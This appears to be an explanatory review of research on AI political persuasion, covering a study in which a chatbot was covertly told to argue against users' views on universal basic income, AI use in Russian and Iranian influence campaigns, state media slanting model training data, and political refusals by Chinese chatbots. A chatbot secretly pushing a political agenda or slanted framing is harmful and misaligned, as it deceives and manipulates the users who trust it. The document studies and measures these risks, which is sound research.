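Whoever controls a popular chatbot could slip political arguments into conversations people are already having, without paying them to talk about politics. This might work better than the paid conversations did, because people may trust a chatbot they use every day and would see its arguments repeatedly. It might also work much worse, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Velez and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2026 with a chatbot they built and gave a hidden agenda. Over eight weeks it moved opinions by 0.034 SD, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

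### A general-purpose chatbot with a hidden goal

The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. The platform worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

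The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI). The instruction limited these arguments to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

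Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it. Few Americans have firm views on it, and many everyday conversations about work and money lead naturally to it. AI companies may also have a motive to promote it, as a response to job losses their products may cause.

The effect of the hidden persuasion is only just distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD, and it is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers specified in advance. On their hypothetical ballot, hidden persuasion shifted votes by an estimated 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment, which included only one of the three UBI questions, showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

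### Why the effect was ten times smaller

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's 92,000 conversations, or roughly two per person.

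The complier effect shows how much of the gap this explains. Some of the mentions did not clearly argue the side the chatbot was supposed to take. If we count only the conversations that did, the instruction raised the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. The effect on the people it reached is therefore

0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07 SD

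This is about a fifth of what it would be if rarity were the whole explanation, which is close to 0.36. So even people who received the message moved much less than people who had an open conversation.

Timing probably explains part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation moments after it ended, but someone might have read a hidden argument weeks before the survey. They therefore looked separately at the 24% of respondents who, in the 24 hours before the survey, had a conversation suited to raising UBI. The estimated complier effect in this group was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure.

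| Who received what | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to hidden persuasion | 0.034 |
| Those it reached at least once | 0.07 |
| Those it reached, among people with a suitable conversation in the last day | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

The first two steps in the table each double the effect, and the last multiplies it by about two and a half, so limited reach, fading and a weaker message may all matter to a similar degree. This breakdown is rough because the researchers devised the comparison in the third row after seeing the data, its standard error is 0.05, and people who chat about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

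Velez and colleagues think the message was weak because the hidden chatbot mentioned UBI only briefly, in conversations about something else, rather than making a sustained argument. In a typical conversation where it raised UBI, the sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits the experiment with elite debaters, in which an AI lost its advantage when researchers made it write short replies slowly.

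The models were more persuasive when they discussed UBI openly. In a test before launch, a single open conversation about it moved opinions by 0.56 SD with the DeepSeek model and 0.82 SD with Claude. The models were less suited to arguing against UBI in passing, because they raised it less often when told to oppose it and often acknowledged its benefits first. The hidden effect was correspondingly smaller among people who had supported UBI (0.022 SD) than among those who had opposed it (0.057 SD), although supporters moved more than opponents in the open conversations.

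Secrecy doesn't seem to be the problem either. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue to about half of all participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give the others a balanced account. They also paid people to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later but was undetectable by nine weeks. The topic was different and the researchers had not registered this test in advance, so the comparison with UBI is loose. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without telling them it is trying to, provided they discuss the subject with it.

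Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure did not produce more persuasion. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's opinions did not move detectably more. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if every conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that.

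### What users noticed

People in the hidden-persuasion group were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD each (about 0.13 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale). These results are only just statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions asked.

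Users' trust in the platform did not fall, and neither did the number of messages they sent. But they were paid to use it, so message counts are a poor guide to whether ordinary users would leave. Their stated willingness to continue is probably better evidence, though people don't always do what they say.

The open conversation raised participants' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD, about 12 times as much as the hidden version did. It was also about ten times as persuasive, so hiding the agenda seems to have reduced suspicion and persuasion by similar proportions. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and more of its users would presumably notice and could switch to a competitor. A regime that blocks competing chatbots would have less reason to worry about users leaving.

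### Limits in both directions

Parts of the experiment's design probably made the effect larger than it would be in practice. Payment kept people talking to the chatbot, and the researchers added features to steer them towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, where people have firmer opinions.

Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not give the chatbot slanted sources on UBI or train the models to be more persuasive, although such training had a substantial effect in the British experiments. Participants had used the chatbot for only about a month before the hidden persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. A company could also slant answers across many subjects for years,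 although outside auditors who regularly asked the chatbot the same questions would then have more chances to detect the slant.

We also don't know how long the effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Their participants were not typical voters, since 51% were registered Democrats, 16% registered Republicans, and 83% had voted in 2024.

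This is good evidence that occasional asides from a chatbot change few minds within a couple of months, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot that slants its answers when people ask about politics. The test with social media is closer to that second case, and its effect was about five times as large.

### How often people bring up politics

If a chatbot persuades best on subjects that users raise themselves, its political influence depends on how often they raise politics. On the experimental platform, only about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

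Anthropic has published similar figures for Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of political conversations then rose sharply.

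| Period | Elections or voting | Politics, broadly defined |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the November 2024 election | Just over 1% | Not reported |
| One week in late September 2026 | 0.51% | 5.75% |
| Election Day 2026 | More than 5% | About 10% |

The 2024 figure, from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, covers all the company's products, including those businesses build on its models, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

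The share of chatbot conversations that count as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, counted only conversations that were mainly about politics or public records. In April and May 2026, these made up about 0.5% of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of them ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later. These figures are only for Claude, whose most common uses include business and homework, and people may use other chatbots differently.

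A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. In the eight-week experiment, UBI came up in 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of users, because each user had about 65 conversations. If elections came up at random in 0.51% of conversations, about 28% of people would discuss them at least once in 65 conversations. The true share is probably lower, because some people raise politics repeatedly. Mentions of UBI were also concentrated among some users. If the chatbot had mentioned UBI at random, almost 90% of all users would have encountered it.

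Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. This is less reassuring for minor contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent races. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, and other voters who rely on chatbots for races that get little news coverage. Even engaged voters may know almost nothing about a candidate for judge. Campaign messages and chatbots have had some of their largest effects in this situation, so a slanted answer might quite easily change how these people vote.

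### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to pay to get people into a political conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks.

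They then tried several ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot. An advertising campaign on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. The cost of persuading one person is the cost of a conversation or advertisement divided by its assumed lasting effect.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
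|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), which summarizes the published version, gives almost the same range for AI, $48 to $75. AI looks cheaper, but only because Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would work as well outside the survey as in it, while an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest of their experts' estimates. With the median estimate of 14%, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded person would cost about $7. Advertising becomes cheaper than AI if it keeps more than about 2% of its effect.

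The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who came through Meta engaged with it less than survey participants did. But newer models are more persuasive, and real campaign contact has near-zero effects in general elections, which gives some support to heavily discounting the estimated effect of advertising. The claim that AI costs less per voter is therefore plausible but far from established.

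Reaching large numbers of people is harder. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing it to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade fewer of them, 21,000. But with the median discount, the YouTube advertising would persuade about 290,000, and a campaign can keep showing advertisements to people who would never agree to a conversation.

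The owner of a popular chatbot avoids these recruitment costs because people already use it every day. But they mostly want help with things other than politics, and Velez and colleagues found that adding a sentence or two about politics to that help has very little effect.

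## AI in real influence campaigns

Governments and parties that don't own a popular chatbot can still use AI to write articles, posts and messages for other channels. This could make propaganda cheaper to produce, help it reach more people, or make it more persuasive to those who see it. Real campaigns provide decent evidence of cheaper production and a few cases of wider reach. There is no good evidence that AI has made their propaganda more persuasive, though hardly anyone has measured this outside a survey.

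### A fake news site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet until December 2023, when the BBC and Clemson University revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. It published more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper.

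Until September 2023, the operators copied these background articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. They then began rewriting articles with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Some of the new articles accidentally included notes from the model, which revealed the switch. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used 22,889 articles to compare the site before and after the switch.

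The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day once it used AI. To avoid exaggerating the increase, Wack and colleagues compared this output with a busy earlier period rather than the two quiet months just before the change. But copying an article takes almost no effort, so AI may not have saved much work on the writing. It may have helped more with choosing articles, since the operators also had it score each one's importance. Wack and colleagues say they also can't rule out that the operators were expanding anyway and adopted AI as part of that.

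Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model that treats groups of words that tend to appear together as topics, and estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of each article's mix, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article is divided more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this measures the variety of topics within each article, not across the site. A site with 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. AI could translate Russian state media into English and add the desired slant to Fox News articles, so the operators could use material that had not suited them before.

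To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and measured agreement with each article's main claim on a five-point scale. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI did not make the articles more persuasive, but a propagandist still benefits from matching the partisan writers whose work the site used to copy. The survey did not measure how many people would have read these articles on their own.

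### Propaganda written by GPT-3

An earlier experiment found that AI could be nearly as persuasive as human propagandists. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, using six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Russia or Iran. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of the same subjects.

| What people read on the subject | Share who agreed with the main claim |
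|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from better-written instructions | 52.7% |

These figures imply a persuasion rate of about 30% for the original articles and 25% for the unedited GPT-3 ones. The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the same survey answers that measured their effect. Some of those articles scored well by chance.

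The claims were also obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico. Goldstein says in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) that AI propaganda might move opinions less when people are choosing between two parties' candidates. This fits the pattern in American campaigns, where messages work best on subjects voters know little about.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so they would presumably write better articles. AI has also beaten elite debaters in paid conversations, but its lead depended on long, fast replies to a person who kept reading, an advantage that an article on a website doesn't have.

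### Russian and Iranian operations in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its work seemed intended to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign ran a research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The employees, rather than AI, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

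According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains the rating. The operatives said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

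This was a success, but it came from deceiving a school, and AI's ability to argue contributed little. The rating also reflects who responded, not how many people changed their minds. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they hadn't caused, so such reports are poor evidence of an operation's influence.

The Iranian campaign depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI thinks the operators may have been a commercial firm working for a client.

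Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. If he is right, AI widened the campaign's reach by improving its writing, while the comments it mass-produced went mostly unnoticed. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measured effect. Some of the articles also did not have to convince an editor, because they appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without prior review.

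In both campaigns, OpenAI found that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did. Its investigator Ben Nimmo made a similar point to reporters in 2024, when the company published its first report on such operations. According to KQED, he thought AI increased volume and improved translation but didn't solve the main problem, distribution.

### Politicians who want the AI to be noticed

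Political campaigns within a country often use AI openly. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. The interviewees included fact-checkers and officials in both places, and political consultants and influencers in India. Many saw relatively few realistic fake videos of candidates, though they had expected a lot of them. Indian creators made cartoonish images and songs that flattered or mocked politicians, and some candidates approved AI versions of their own voices to send greetings or give speeches in other languages.

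One consultant deliberately made images look artificial, because people who understand the story "do not care whether the image is real". Creators also feared defamation charges and damage to their reputations. These fears restrain people who post under a name they want to protect, but not anonymous accounts or foreign governments. They would presumably have little effect on a ruling party that controls the courts.

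In Taiwan, people worried more about online discussion being flooded with posts. After an official alert mistranslated a satellite launch as a missile, a burst of posts about it appeared, varied using AI. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, described the general tactic as "crowding out" democratic discussion. King and colleagues found Chinese officials doing something similar by hand. Daepp and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helped propagandists work in more languages, turn text into video, and make coordinated posts look less alike.

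Rewording the same message across many posts can also make an opinion seem more widely shared. According to Daepp and colleagues, *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* found that people were more likely to see reworded messages than identical ones as a sign of genuine agreement. Like fake accounts, reworded posts could help a regime deter protest without persuading anyone.

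The interviews date from 2024 and describe how people used AI, but not what effect it had. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) report 93 later interviews in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They found that political elites' use of AI depended more on local political, economic and social conditions than on what the technology could do. Elites mostly adapted their existing propaganda methods. Beacken and colleagues argue that this use of AI strengthens elites and erodes democratic norms. Interviews are good evidence about why politicians adopt AI, but they can't show how much power they would have had without it.

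### Text messages in the American midterms

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms tried using AI chatbots to talk with voters, an approach that had worked well in studies with paid participants. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can exchange texts with thousands of voters in a day, recording what they care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. A Democratic candidate in West Virginia used them although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

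One campaign told CBS that 1.7% of the voters it targeted with a chatbot replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get about 1,700 replies. If the chatbot lastingly persuaded 5% of the people who replied, the campaign would gain 85 votes, or about one for every 1,200 people it texted. Chen and colleagues assumed 5% for conversations about university fees, and that is probably optimistic for a partisan race. The average for ordinary campaign contact is similar, at about one vote per 800 contacts, and was itself indistinguishable from zero. Texting might still be worthwhile because it needs so little labour.

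### Whether the effects should be visible by now

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than any human, we should see its effects, and we don't. He thinks studies of AI persuasion are misleading because their participants have already agreed to listen.

His main evidence is the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

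This rules out an enormous effect, but not much else. The right comparison is with how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. If the advertisements had gained them half a point, a four-point error in the other direction would have hidden it. Most advertisements do very little, so the failure of ones made with AI is weak evidence about what AI can do in conversation. The low response to text messages is better evidence for his view.

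Tadepalli also calls AI-assisted foreign operations "hilariously" ineffective, since none of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the six-point scale. His evidence was out of date when he wrote in November 2026, because OpenAI had described the Category 5 operation a month earlier. But that operation isn't evidence that AI changed many minds either, so his broader point still holds.

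Successful operations may go undetected. OpenAI can only report on people who use its own models, and Linvill told NPR that the Russians' reliance on ChatGPT helped get them caught, so the known cases may be the careless ones. OpenAI reported on the Iranian articles about 15 months after they began appearing in July 2025. Outside monitoring has also weakened. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency all cut offices that had exchanged information with companies about foreign influence. There may well be many more operations than we know about, but it is harder to believe that they have had very large effects, because a big shift in public opinion would show up in polls even if its cause stayed hidden.

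Another reply is that campaigns adopted AI only recently. This is reasonable for persuasive conversations, which campaigns were only experimenting with in 2026, but less convincing for cheap text, which DC Weekly was already using in 2023.

Almost nobody measures the effects of real influence campaigns that use AI. OpenAI reports the number of articles and likes, and campaigns report how many people answered. A simple experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect on votes. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve both the quality and quantity of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world, and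 that we understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

Tadepalli's conclusion therefore seems right about dramatic effects, but effects as small as those of ordinary campaigning could easily exist unnoticed. He also deliberately leaves out cases where AI controls a platform and decides what people see. His argument applies to campaigns that must compete for attention, and much less to a government that can put its message in front of everyone.

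### When cheaper production matters

Cheaper production doesn't directly increase either exposure or acceptance. Publishing ten times as many articles won't help if the same few people read them.

Cheaper production can still help indirectly. It lets people write for audiences whose language they don't speak well, as the Iranian operators did. It also lets a campaign write many versions of a message, test them and keep the best, although American advertisers have gained only modestly from this. When the aim is to crowd out discussion of a subject, as in Taiwan, the quantity of posts may matter more than whether anyone finds them convincing. Propagandists might also reach people who would never visit their websites by publishing material that chatbots repeat.

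## Government influence on what chatbots say

A government can influence a chatbot without owning it. Companies train language models on text from the internet, and governments publish much of that text. Propagandists can plant articles for chatbots to find when they search the web, and a government with power over a developer can order changes. The evidence suggests that planted articles have had limited success so far, while control of a country's media and orders to developers probably both change what chatbots say.

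### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of Chinese state media through five studies and then compared 37 other countries. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then looked for long sequences of words from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

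Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) repeats the study's finding that copies of state articles outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. But that ratio counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web and only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking state media. State text is also easy to collect. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, points out that state outlets in China, Russia, Turkey and Qatar are free to read, while leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block the software that gathers text for AI companies.

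AI companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised official phrases. The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the text was in the models' training data, but not that it changed their answers.

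The third study tested cause and effect directly on a small model, Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. The researchers trained copies of it further on scripted articles, other state-controlled news or random Chinese web pages. Almost 80% of the time, a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other texts had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

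So scripted news can cause a slant, but this experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to outweigh the articles, and the articles came last, when training tends to have the most influence.

With commercial models, the researchers could vary only the language of the question. A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so if state media influence its answers, the Chinese ones should be more favourable to China's government. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the original language of each. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions that weren't about China. When an AI model judged instead, the figure was 84% for answers from GPT-4o and 88% for those from Claude Opus. The fifth study found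 much the same with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

The language of the question causes this difference, but that doesn't prove that state media are responsible. Chinese people might write more favourably about their country than foreigners do even without direction from the state. The percentages also show only how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not how much more favourable it was.

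The comparison of 37 countries is correlational. Each country is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so its media should supply much of the text in that language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the country's government and leaders in the local language than in English. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the explanation isn't simply that models are more positive in some languages. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For instance, people who are afraid to criticise their government leave favourable text online even if they don't read state media.

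The researchers ran these audits between late 2023 and early 2025, and Solomon Messing, one of the team, later repeated several of them on newer models. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, which measures how closely the two are related, not how slanted the answers are. Every model was still more favourable about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases from memory, but they completed more of the ordinary web phrases too, so this probably reflects better memory in general rather than a growing share of state media in their training.

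State media are the most likely explanation for these results taken together, though the size of their effect on commercial models is unknown.

### Kremlin claims about Ukraine

Recent tests of what chatbots repeat about the war in Ukraine are more reassuring. Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* describes a March 2025 study in which ten chatbots repeated Kremlin falsehoods 33% of the time. Seven of them cited articles from the Pravda network, a Moscow-based operation that publishes large numbers of pro-Russian stories online.

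In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report a far larger test. Their software wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news sources much more often.

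Greene and Shapiro think earlier tests exaggerated the problem because they relied on a few questions, and it was unclear how those were chosen. The preprint of their study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, adds that those tests did not properly account for uncertainty in the models' answers. The choice of chatbot also matters. *Stochastic lies*, an early audit of three chatbots, found major differences in how accurately they handled Russian disinformation. In Greene and Shapiro's test, the best model depended on the measure: Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. Chatbots may also have improved since March 2025.

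*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a similar result. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, which is a concern because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots still citing Russian propaganda, a finding compatible with a low average rate.

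These results conflict less with those of Waight and colleagues than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Greene and Shapiro counted answers that repeated a known narrative, left the Kremlin's view uncorrected or cited a propaganda site. Waight and colleagues asked which of two answers was more favorable to a government. A chatbot could describe Xi more warmly in Chinese than in English without making a false claim in either language. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that models that look neutral on standard accuracy tests can still frame the war in Ukraine with a stable slant.

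Differences in method explain why the numbers look far apart, but the influence is probably also weaker in the Russian case. The Pravda network is trying to add claims to a subject that independent journalists have covered extensively. A government that has controlled its country's media for decades supplies much of the local-language material about its leaders, and its censors have removed much of the rest. Developers can also stop a chatbot from citing known propaganda sites, but official wording on millions of ordinary pages is much harder to filter out.

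If this is right, a government has more influence over chatbots at home than abroad, and some of that influence is a by-product of the media control it already has. It could even influence foreign models that it doesn't regulate, provided its citizens use them in their own language.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to answer

China also regulates its developers directly. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and issued rules for generative AI that summer. The rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that harms the nation's image or incites people to overturn the socialist system (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before release. In 2024, 238 services did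 so.

The regulator also audits how models respond to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign between April and July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had got better at blocking sensitive political content.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that Chinese censors suppress. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused less than 3% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

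Some answers left out central facts or got them wrong. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model did not mention the Great Firewall and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be an ordinary mistake, since the American models were also completely wrong 6 to 10% of the time. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek was completely wrong about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM only about 8%. Refusals are therefore much stronger evidence of censorship than false answers.

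Pan and Xu's study is observational, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. But the main alternative explanations don't fit the results very well. If censored training data were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter most. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. If Chinese models were just less capable, they should also have refused far more often than American models on less sensitive subjects, but the gap there was much smaller. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models from before the rules took effect, refused least of the four, although its academic origins could also explain this.

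Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. This suggests that the slant doesn't come only from Chinese state media in the training data, because a slant from that source alone should be much weaker in English.

A government that wants to hide information probably benefits more when a chatbot leaves it out than when the chatbot refuses to answer. Users can infer from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, and obvious censorship has sometimes prompted Chinese internet users to look for what they were missing. They get no such hint from an answer that omits the Great Firewall. Pan and Xu did not test how users react, so this is only a guess based on research on older kinds of censorship.

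### Grok and visible tampering

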